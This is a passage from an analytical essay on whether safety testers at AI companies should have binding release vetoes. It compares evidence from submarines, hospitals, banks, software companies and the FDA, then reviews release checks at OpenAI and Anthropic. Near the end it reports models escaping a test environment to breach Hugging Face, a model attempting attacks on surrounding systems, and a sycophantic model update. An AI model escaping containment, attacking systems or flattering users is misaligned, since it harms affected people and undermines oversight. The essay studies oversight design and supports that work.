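Luck is a poor explanation if the Navy would otherwise have kept losing submarines at the old rate. It would then have expected about 13 losses in the 40 years before Sullivan testified, with roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of losing one or none. But the old rate is an average over 48 years that began with the submarines of the First World War. If losses had already slowed to one every ten years by 1963, the Navy would have expected four, with about a 9% chance of losing one or none.

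Better design is a stronger rival explanation. After Thresher sank, the Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive and then changed its design and operating requirements. The depth limit may have mattered, since an analysis published by the U.S. Naval Institute links the apparent cause of the sinking to an increase in operating depth. Sullivan found deficiencies in specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures, and correcting any of them could have prevented later losses without anyone stopping a certification.

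The loss of Scorpion, an uncertified submarine that operated in the same years as certified ones, is not evidence for SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan thought the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed, and NAVSEA says the cause is unknown. Scorpion also lacked the design changes that followed Thresher, according to The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013), so comparing it with certified submarines would not isolate the effect of certification.

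In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review found that success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy lost no certified submarine during this period, so counting sinkings could not have revealed that the programme was getting weaker, and someone had to inspect the work to find out.

### Stopping doctors in Michigan

Hospital infections are common enough to count every month. Doctors in intensive care often insert a central venous catheter, a tube into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of up to 28,000 deaths a year from these infections in American intensive care units.

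The project asked doctors to follow five practices: wash their hands, cover themselves and the patient with full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove catheters patients no longer needed. A colleague, usually a nurse, went through a checklist while the doctor inserted the catheter. If the doctor skipped a step, staff stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency.

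A nurse could object only when the doctor had left out a step everyone had agreed on, and could not overrule the doctor's decision that a patient needed a catheter. A correct objection might delay the procedure by a few minutes while the doctor put on a gown.

The analysis covered 103 units, most of them in Michigan. For every 1,000 days that patients spent with a catheter, the average number of infections fell from 7.7 before the project to 1.4 at 16 to 18 months after it. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

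Letting nurses stop doctors was only one part of the project. The units also trained staff, put supplies on a single cart, discussed every day whether to remove catheters, and gave teams regular figures on their infections. They ran a separate programme to improve safety culture at the same time. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock the disinfectant chlorhexidine. When the project began, 19% of the hospitals included it in their catheter kits, and six weeks after the letter 84% stocked it. A better disinfectant could have prevented many infections even if no nurse had interrupted a doctor.

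Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts separately. They also lacked the money to observe insertions, so they could not count how often anyone stopped one. They had no comparison group because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date.

Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the project. This is less of a concern because the 53 units that reported continuously from the start showed a larger fall, of about 85% after adjustment, compared with 66% for all units. Generous reporting is also a less likely explanation for the improvement because infection-control staff who did not work for the units collected the figures.

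### The English attempt to match it

England tried to reproduce the result between 2009 and 2011. Its design was better at separating the programme's effect from other changes, because groups of hospitals joined at different times and those still waiting could serve as a comparison. *Matching Michigan* (Bion, Richardson and Hibbert, 2013) reports that infections fell significantly both in the hospitals that had started and in those that had not.

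The infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 overall at the end, close to Michigan's final figure. But each new group started at about the rate the previous one had already reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell at the same rate. English hospitals had been under official pressure to reduce infections for years, and the government had been promoting nearly the same catheter practices since 2007. The figures also have a weakness that Michigan's did not, because units chose how to collect their own data. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that detection and reporting varied substantially.

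The English result makes it harder to credit Michigan's programme with the fall in infections there, since rates might have been falling anyway. Pronovost and colleagues had argued against this because infections did not fall as much outside the state. Dixon-Woods and her team also cite a later randomised trial in which hospitals using the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend. The programme probably did work in some places, but the trial also tested the whole package rather than the power to stop work alone.

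England was also a poor test of the power to stop work, because many units hardly used it. For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. Staff in only eight of the 17 understood that they should go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the catheter, and staff in only two did so consistently. Others treated it as a form to fill in afterwards, when it was too late to stop the insertion.

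Rank mattered a great deal. One junior doctor described inserting catheters wearing only gloves because the senior doctor on duty did it that way and would not allow anything else. In another hospital, a nurse could order junior doctors to put on gowns and masks because the lead consultant had made it clear that the order was also the consultant's.

In one unit that changed completely, the consultants chose senior nurses to watch insertions and encouraged them to interrupt. The nurses watched the consultants as well, so that junior staff could see the rule applied to everyone. Infections there fell from an unexpectedly high rate to zero. The unit had also just discovered how bad its figures were, which shocked the staff into acting, so the nurses' authority doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, the case suggests that a junior tester at an AI company who has a formal veto may not use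 it against a senior researcher unless other senior people have visibly accepted the same treatment.

Hospitals can also greatly reduce infections by other means. In Israel, infections in 29 intensive care units fell from 7.4 to 2.1 per 1,000 catheter-days between 2011 and 2019. *Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection* attributes the national programme's results to guidelines, surveillance and feedback. Other bloodstream infections also fell, from 5.3 to 3.4 per 1,000 patient-days, so better general care may again explain part of the improvement.

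### Risk officers and the financial crisis

Banks employ risk officers to limit the losses other staff might cause in pursuit of profit, and the 2008 financial crisis showed which banks had taken too much risk. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) used hand-collected information to build an index of how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised their risk management.

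The index combines six measures of the bank's risk officer and the board committee that oversees risk, such as whether the bank has a senior risk officer, how much financial expertise the directors have and how often they meet. A statistical method called principal component analysis weights the six measures so that a single score captures as much of the difference between banks as possible. A high score means that risk managers have standing and independence, but they may still be unable to refuse a trade.

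Banks that scored well in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that later collapsed. The 2013 version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* found that high scorers also had fewer bad loans during the crisis, better returns, and lower tail risk, meaning smaller average losses on their shares' worst days of the year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

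Strong risk officers may not explain the lower risk, because a cautious board might hire a respected risk officer and also avoid dubious mortgages whoever held the post. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution between banks. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risk influenced both its later risk and its choice of controls. But a new chief executive who made a bank more careful could still have improved both its score and its safety.

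The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some banks therefore added them because of the law rather than because they had become more cautious.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared these banks with others that already complied, and compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, so a simple before-and-after study could easily have credited the new officers by mistake.

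This finding does not necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, because a bank can create a post without giving its holder much influence. The law required the officer to have relevant experience and report to the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues do not list a right to block anything among its requirements. Their study also used a fairly small sample of 94 banks, and its results apply best to banks near the size thresholds.

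A risk officer may make other executives bolder. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that banks' holdings of new, untested derivatives soared after many banks appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that the officers favoured these products as a way to earn more for a given amount of risk. They also point to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible then feel freer to do something irresponsible. An AI company that appoints a prominent head of safety with no power over releases could have the same problem.

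### Mortgages that a risk manager could refuse

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), the study that comes closest to testing a veto, examined about 76,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. Loan officers, whom the bank rewarded for lending more, could approve safer applications by themselves. A risk manager on a fixed salary made the final decision on riskier ones.

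The bank's computer rated each applicant, with 1 as the best score. Until May 2009, risk managers decided only on loans larger than the value of the home. After that, they also decided on some smaller loans, including those worth 90% to 100% of the home's value if the applicant was rated 6 or worse. Loan officers still decided if the applicant was rated 5 or better. The table, which uses figures from Berg's presentation of the study, shows how many borrowers on either side of that cutoff defaulted within two years.

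| Loans worth 90% to 100% of the home | Applicants rated 5 | Applicants rated 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2009 | 9.36% (loan officer decides) | 14.15% (loan officer decides) |
| From May 2009 | 4.36% (loan officer decides) | 2.54% (risk manager decides) |

Defaults fell in both groups as the economy improved. Before the change, applicants rated 6 defaulted about one and a half times as often as those rated 5. If that ratio had held, about 6.6% of applicants rated 6 would have defaulted after the change, but only 2.54% did. Berg also estimated a reduction of more than half after adjusting for differences between borrowers and loans.

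Berg checked with staff that the bank did not use the same line to set prices or change any other part of the process. The loan officers had the same training and software on both sides of the line, so neither can explain the sudden drop.

Loan officers could get around the rule by changing the figures they had entered until an application no longer needed a risk manager. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) had found loan officers making repeated attempts of this kind to get applications past a cut-off. In the mortgage study, Berg used the first figures officers entered to correct for this. The estimated effect became slightly smaller and less certain, but it did not disappear. A launch team at an AI company could try something similar by rerunning a test until the model scored just below the level that requires a tester's approval.

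Berg concludes that the risk managers helped because their incentives differed from the loan officers'. The bank blamed the risk managers, not the loan officers, if too many loans went bad. The risk managers did not have better information, since they never met the borrowers and worked from documents the loan officers sent them. Their involvement also helped about as much when the loan officer was experienced as when the officer was not. This supports the commercial-pressure argument for a veto more than the argument based on what testers know.

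Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw, and the bank expected them to approve a certain share. Even so, many of their refusals were probably false alarms. By Berg's rough formula, the loans they refused would have defaulted at about twice the average rate, or 10% where the average was 5%. At that rate, about nine in ten of those borrowers would have kept up their payments for at least two years. The refusals could still make sense for the bank, because it earned a margin of only about 1% a year on a loan and could lose much more on a default.

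DeYoung (2014), in *Session on "Risk Management"*, praised the study but asked why the bank had introduced the rule in a downturn and not during the boom before it. Perhaps the extra caution is worth its cost only when defaults are high. DeYoung also asked what had happened to the bank's earnings and growth, which the default figures do not measure.

### Separating the power to stop from everything else

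Berg's is the only one of these results that separates the effect of the power to refuse from the effects of training, checklists and a change in culture. SUBSAFE and the Michigan project introduced all of these together, so their figures are at most evidence for the combination. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures risk managers' standing, and the Dodd-Frank study tests whether creating a risk manager's post helps. Neither compares risk managers who could refuse with those who could not.

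Even Berg's study does not isolate the effect of the veto. When the bank gave risk managers the final decision, it also gave each application a second reader, and loan officers may have prepared applications more carefully because they knew someone would check them. A risk manager who could only advise would have provided some of the same benefits. To measure the veto's separate effect, the bank would have had to randomly assign applications to either binding or advisory review by a risk manager.

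An AI company releases too few models to run that experiment on launches. The company could instead run the experiment on smaller, more frequent decisions, such as which customers get access to a model with fewer restrictions. Reviewers' objections would be final for a random half of the requests, and managers could overrule objections for the other half. After a year, the company could compare, for each group, how many customers had misused the model and how many harmless customers it had turned away.

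## What a veto costs when it is wrong

In Berg's mortgage study, the risk managers' refusals could make sense for the bank even though most were probably mistaken. The same would be true of a veto over AI releases if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits lost by holding back safe models.

### When one veto pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of proposed releases that are unsafe, *s* the share of unsafe releases that the veto-holder stops, and *f* the share of safe releases that the veto-holder blocks by mistake. *H* is the average harm that stopping an unsafe release avoids, and *D* is the average cost of blocking a safe one. The veto is worth having if

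*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

At the invented company in the earlier example, which plans 100 releases, *p* is 10%, *s* is 80% and *f* is 10%, so a binding veto stops 8 unsafe releases and 9 safe ones. The veto does more good than harm if 8*H* is more than 9*D*, which means an unsafe release must do at least about 1.1 times as much damage as a mistaken block. That condition is easy to meet if the danger is a large cyberattack and a mistaken block costs two weeks of sales, but much harder if "unsafe" includes a model that occasionally insults a customer.

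Once the veto exists, executives might appoint someone agreeable to hold it, which would lower *s*. *H* excludes harm that a competitor's similar model would have caused anyway.

### Adding a second and a third veto

Suppose the company gives a veto to a second group, which has the same error rates as the first and judges independently of it. The second group sees only the 83 models that the first let through, 81 of which are safe.

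| | Unsafe releases stopped | Safe releases blocked | Pays if *H* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First veto | 8 | 9 | about 1.1 *D* |
| Second veto adds | 1.6 | 8.1 | about 5 *D* |
| Third veto adds | 0.32 | 7.29 | about 23 *D* |

Each extra veto is worth adding only if the ratio of *H* to *D* is at least 4.5 times as high as the previous veto required, because the previous group has already blocked most of the unsafe models and few of the safe ones. The fourth signature in Mowshowitz's proposal would be worth requiring only if *H* were above about 100 *D*.

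*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how the arrangement of decision-makers affects an organisation's mistakes. In what it calls a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones. A company in which any of several groups can veto a release is a hierarchy in this sense, even if the groups are equal in rank.

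Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives a simple way to choose between the two. If two reviewers examine every project, the organisation should require both approvals when the projects they disagree about would lose money on average. Otherwise, one approval should be enough. In the invented example, the two groups would disagree about 3.2 unsafe models and 16.2 safe ones. Holding all of them back is worthwhile only if *H* is above about 5 *D*, the same threshold as for the second veto in the table.

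The table probably overstates the value of the extra vetoes, because it assumes that the groups' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose one of the two unsafe models that the first group misses has a flaw that none of the company's tests can detect. The second group would then catch 0.8 unsafe models instead of 1.6 while still blocking 8.1 safe ones, and the bar would rise to about 10 *D*. Shared false alarms would lower the bar, because a second group that misreads the same result as the first blocks no additional models. A second veto is therefore worth most if its holder runs different tests.

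Reviewers may also relax when they know somebody else will check. In the 1985 draft of their main article, Sah and Stiglitz find that it is rational for reviewers in a hierarchy to set a lower standard than reviewers in a polyarchy, whose approval is final. If two relaxed groups each caught 60% of unsafe models and blocked 5% of safe ones, together they would stop 8.4 unsafe releases and 8.8 safe ones. The company would be paying for two reviews to get roughly the result of one strict review.

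Having new reviewers reconsider rejected projects can reduce errors more than adding another veto. Sah and Stiglitz show that the right mixture of hierarchy and polyarchy makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. Suppose two groups must both approve a model, but if either objects, a separate pair reviews it and can clear it. With the original error rates, this stops about 9.2 of the 10 unsafe models and blocks only about 3 of the 90 safe ones. But it needs up to four independent reviews, which take time and people. If a launch team could keep requesting new pairs, it would eventually get almost any model approved.

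### What a veto adds to advice

The calculation so far includes every unsafe release the veto stops, but executives would have stopped some of those on advice alone. The veto changes the outcome only when executives would have rejected the objection, so only those cases count towards its benefits and harms.

Suppose executives are good judges who would accept 7 of the testers' 8 sound objections and reject 6 of the 9 mistaken ones. Making the objections binding then stops one more unsafe release and six more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is above 6 *D*. Now suppose the testers are just as accurate, but commercial pressure leads executives to reject 6 of the 8 sound objections as well as 6 of the 9 mistaken ones. The veto then stops six more releases of each kind, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is above *D*.

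American drug regulation gives some idea of how often decision-makers reject expert advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask a committee of outside experts for a non-binding vote on a new drug. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) counted 66 votes against approving a new drug between 2010 and 2021. The FDA approved 8 of those drugs within a year. If AI executives rejected one objection in eight regardless of its merits, a veto at the invented company would stop about one more unsafe release and one more safe release in every hundred releases.

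The longer record is harder to interpret. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 20 of 60 drugs that committees had voted against, excluding votes that a later committee reversed. Half of those approvals came more than about 1.9 years after the vote, so new evidence may have changed the case. Others look more like overrides. The FDA approved the drugs selinexor and olaparib without waiting for the trial results its advisers had wanted to see first.

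The FDA does not sell the drugs it approves. AI executives do sell their models, and might reject advice more often.

### What software companies have measured

Software companies make thousands of changes to their products, so they can count how often they block a safe change and how often they release a faulty one. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5% of changes at Amazon's Prime Video cause an incident serious enough for a formal review. The company freezes all changes during big live events such as football matches, which blocks about 19 safe changes for every faulty one. In tests on past changes, a statistical model caught 79% of the faulty ones, and 93% of its warnings were correct. Kurup and colleagues intend the model to prompt a human review, not to block changes by itself.

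Meta can adjust how many changes it blocks. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali et al., 2024) found that blocking the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of severe incidents. Blocking 10% would have caught 27.9%, and blocking half would have caught 84.6%. The second 5% would have caught about half as many incidents as the first. Meta uses the 5% setting at weekends and the 50% setting at times such as Black Friday, when a failure would affect more people. A better prediction model raised the share caught at the 10% setting to about 42%.

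These studies measure what a block catches, but not how a standing approval process affects an organisation over the years. The usual evidence on that comes from surveys of software staff, such as Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, which analysed more than 9,200 responses. Teams that needed outside approval, for example from a change approval board, released changes much more slowly, with a negligible reduction in failures.

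DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), the group behind the later surveys, asked again in *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. It found that extra approvals led teams to release larger batches of changes less often, which made each release riskier. A slow veto might likewise lead an AI company to pack more new abilities into each model, leaving its testers with more to check at once.

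A survey taken at one moment cannot show that the approvals caused the poor performance. Organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, as DORA acknowledges, so the failures may have come first. Two of the four performance measures are about speed, so any step that takes time lowers the score even if it prevents accidents. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so they may not be typical. The statistical evidence for the link between approvals and performance was weaker than for most other links in the 2019 analysis.

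The surveys are also a poor argument against a veto for technical staff. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends replacing board approval with approval by a colleague during development, along with automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A colleague who understands the work can then block a change by withholding approval, which is also a veto. DORA would keep boards for decisions such as weighing time to market against business risk, which is close to the role that supporters of executive authority want for executives.

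*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, uses company records of more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Approval boards passed over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The major changes were also more complex, so the boards may have prevented some failures by making teams prepare better. But a board that approves everything has an *s* of zero at the meeting itself, and waiting for its approval still delays the firm's changes.

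The FCA's findings support both sides of the argument about process. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures, and so did firms whose approval arrangements had been in place for more than a year.

### When the harm is very large

Most of the failures in these records were outages, which engineers can often repair by restoring the previous version, but the calculation is different for a catastrophe. Suppose only one release in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe, a mistaken block costs $100 million, and testers are as accurate as before. A veto is then worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost more than about $12.5 billion, and a second independent veto is worth adding if it would cost more than about $56 billion. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so on these numbers even the second veto is easy to justify.

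The assumption that testers would catch 80% of catastrophic models is the weak point, because they have never seen the catastrophe and may not know what to test for. If they objected to 10% of catastrophic models and 10% of safe ones, their veto would be no better than blocking 10% of releases at random. It would do more good than harm only if *p* × *H* were greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, and in that case the company would do better to release nothing. A large enough *H* can justify almost any block, so someone who invokes a catastrophe should have to show that the test distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

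A company would need a long time to learn from experience whether a veto was worthwhile. If it made ten releases a year, it would produce a catastrophic model about once a century on average, and its testers would block about 100 safe models in that time. Executives would probably lose patience with the veto long before then.

The case for caution is stronger when a release is irreversible. A company can lift a mistaken block next month, but it cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. If a short delay would produce better evidence, a company that waits loses a few weeks of benefits but can still release later. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a project that a hierarchy rejects is lost permanently, so the model overstates the loss from a temporary block.

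### When delay does harm

A delay can harm people as well as cost money. Two Philadelphia medical centres ran a randomised trial of an alert that made it very hard for doctors to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 14% under standard practice, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. A review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that almost all studies of prescribing alerts reported better prescribing, but it singled out this trial's delays as clinically important.

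Blocking an AI model could do similar damage if hospitals needed it to find flaws in their software before attackers did. It could also keep customers on an older model with weaker safeguards. *D* should include these losses, measured in the same units as the harm. Suppose that at the invented company, each unsafe release would cause 40 deaths and each mistaken block would cause 10. The first veto would prevent 320 deaths and cause 90, while the second would prevent 64 and cause 81.

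## What happened when release checks at AI labs were tested

OpenAI and Anthropic have had formal release checks for several years, and some of those checks have conflicted with a fixed launch date or an executive's wish to release quickly. As far as published accounts show, no tester at either company held a binding veto at the time. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether executives would respect one, but we do have evidence of how weaker checks worked under pressure. Some of that evidence comes from the companies' admissions, and some comes from anonymous employees or a lawsuit between rivals, which deserve more caution.

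### GPT-4 and the joint safety committee

In 2022, while preparing GPT-4, OpenAI had a joint safety committee with Microsoft. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises insider accounts collected by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to these accounts, Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

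TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023. Microsoft ran the test, but it is unclear who authorised it or whether anyone on the committee objected. If the committee's approval was compulsory, its members held something close to a binding veto on paper, which Microsoft bypassed by going ahead without their answer.

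A dispute over a later model came up in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins. Musk is a former investor in OpenAI who now runs a competing AI company. In a sworn video deposition shown in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the dispute, said Sam Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

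Accounts differ on what happened next. According to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, Murati contacted general counsel Jason Kwon and made sure the model went through the board anyway. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, the Piedmont Exedra reported. These accounts conflict if they describe the same model. The jury rejected Musk's claims, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict does not settle whether the model needed a review or got one.

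Murati's testimony is better evidence than Molo's contention because she was describing under oath a conversation she took part in. If her testimony and TokenFeed's account are both accurate, the review took place because a senior executive checked what the chief executive had told her. A tester who received the same message might have had no reason to doubt it and no easy way to ask the general counsel.

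### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, the company's leaders set the launch date, and testers then squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week, although employees complained. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

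OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the Preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team did not want to work that way again. Nobody disputes the one-week schedule, but there is disagreement about whether it did any harm. Employees had expected the model to pass, and the report identifies no danger that the tests missed.

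Two former employees made similar complaints under their own names. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned that February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The Preparedness team had planned for the shortage of time. In April its representative agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the process and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agreement like this makes an objection much less disruptive, because the company can still release a model on schedule.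 However, the testers still had only a week to find any problems.

The Safety Advisory Group knew in advance that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Staff could complain about the schedule but had no power to change it. By fixing the date, OpenAI's leaders also limited how much evidence anyone could gather before advising them.

### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented case of OpenAI launching despite testers' reservations is an update to GPT-4o, because the company published its own account of the mistake. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could affect people's mental health.

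OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, did not specifically report it. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions but launched it, mainly because the users in the trial had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong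 call".

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI does not name the decision-maker in its account, and the testers could not have forced a different decision. At the time, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Results on problems such as hallucination and deception were used more to track progress, and the expert testers' impressions were advisory.

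A veto would have helped only if testers could have used it without a measurement to support their objection. Thiokol's engineers needed the same power on the night before the Challenger launch. Even then, a tester who thought a model was slightly off might not have used the veto. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account it does not say how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often did, a veto based on such impressions would have blocked many good updates, although delaying a routine update for a week does little harm.

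OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when metrics looked good. This widened the grounds for stopping a release but left the decision with the same people. In September 2026, the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, which seems to be in the spirit of the promise.

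### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment that might have forced it to stop development, because it feared having to stop while less careful developers continued. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic says it did not change the rule to get a particular model released. Changing a rule openly and in advance is better than ignoring it when it becomes inconvenient, but the change also meant that nobody found out whether the company would have kept its promise when doing so was expensive.

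Testers who opposed the change could only argue against it, because they have no vote on the policy.

Version 3.0 also made the standard for future safeguards less specific. Anthropic had found lists of required controls "overly rigid" and now recommends that developers of more capable models make a strong argument for safety. It admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It is easier for an employee to check whether the company has installed a particular control than to establish that an argument is too weak, especially when the executives who want to proceed judge the argument.

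### Hugging Face and the Preparedness team

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach happened before any release decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

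OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. After later tests, it concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had therefore protected customers' use of its models better than its own experiments. Staff might have stopped the test if they had been watching it and had the authority to end it.

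Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused the use of advanced models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI has not publicly said who ordered the pause. Staff have had clearer authority in such cases since OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic only that February. The company denied the break-up, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. In its denial, OpenAI told The Next Web that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

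Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for particular dangers. Constantin concluded that no single team could now see all the dangers together. He or she also noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI might reply that Jain can see them all, since these leaders all report to her. The new arrangement could improve testing if specialists work more closely with the engineers who build the models. No published evidence links the change to a bad release decision.

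OpenAI's management could make this change without the testers' consent. Akash had proposed giving the head of that team a veto. If OpenAI had done so without protecting the post, a reorganisation could have left it unclear who held the veto, or whether anyone did.

### How OpenAI slowed down and then cleared Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until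 it had the right safeguards.

Here a written rule affected OpenAI's work before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous. As of August 18, a significant amount of Astra's training and testing was still on hold, and the company was moving safety research to the more secure systems first. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, and it acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. This is evidence against the view that executives will always put speed first, although OpenAI's executives made these decisions soon after an embarrassing break-in.

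OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The company published some of the evidence for this judgement. In tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the August delay cannot be the only cause.

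A tester and an executive might disagree about whether 91.5% is enough. Astra's refusals were only one layer of protection, and OpenAI initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Still, a security engineer could reasonably have wanted a better result before anyone else got access.

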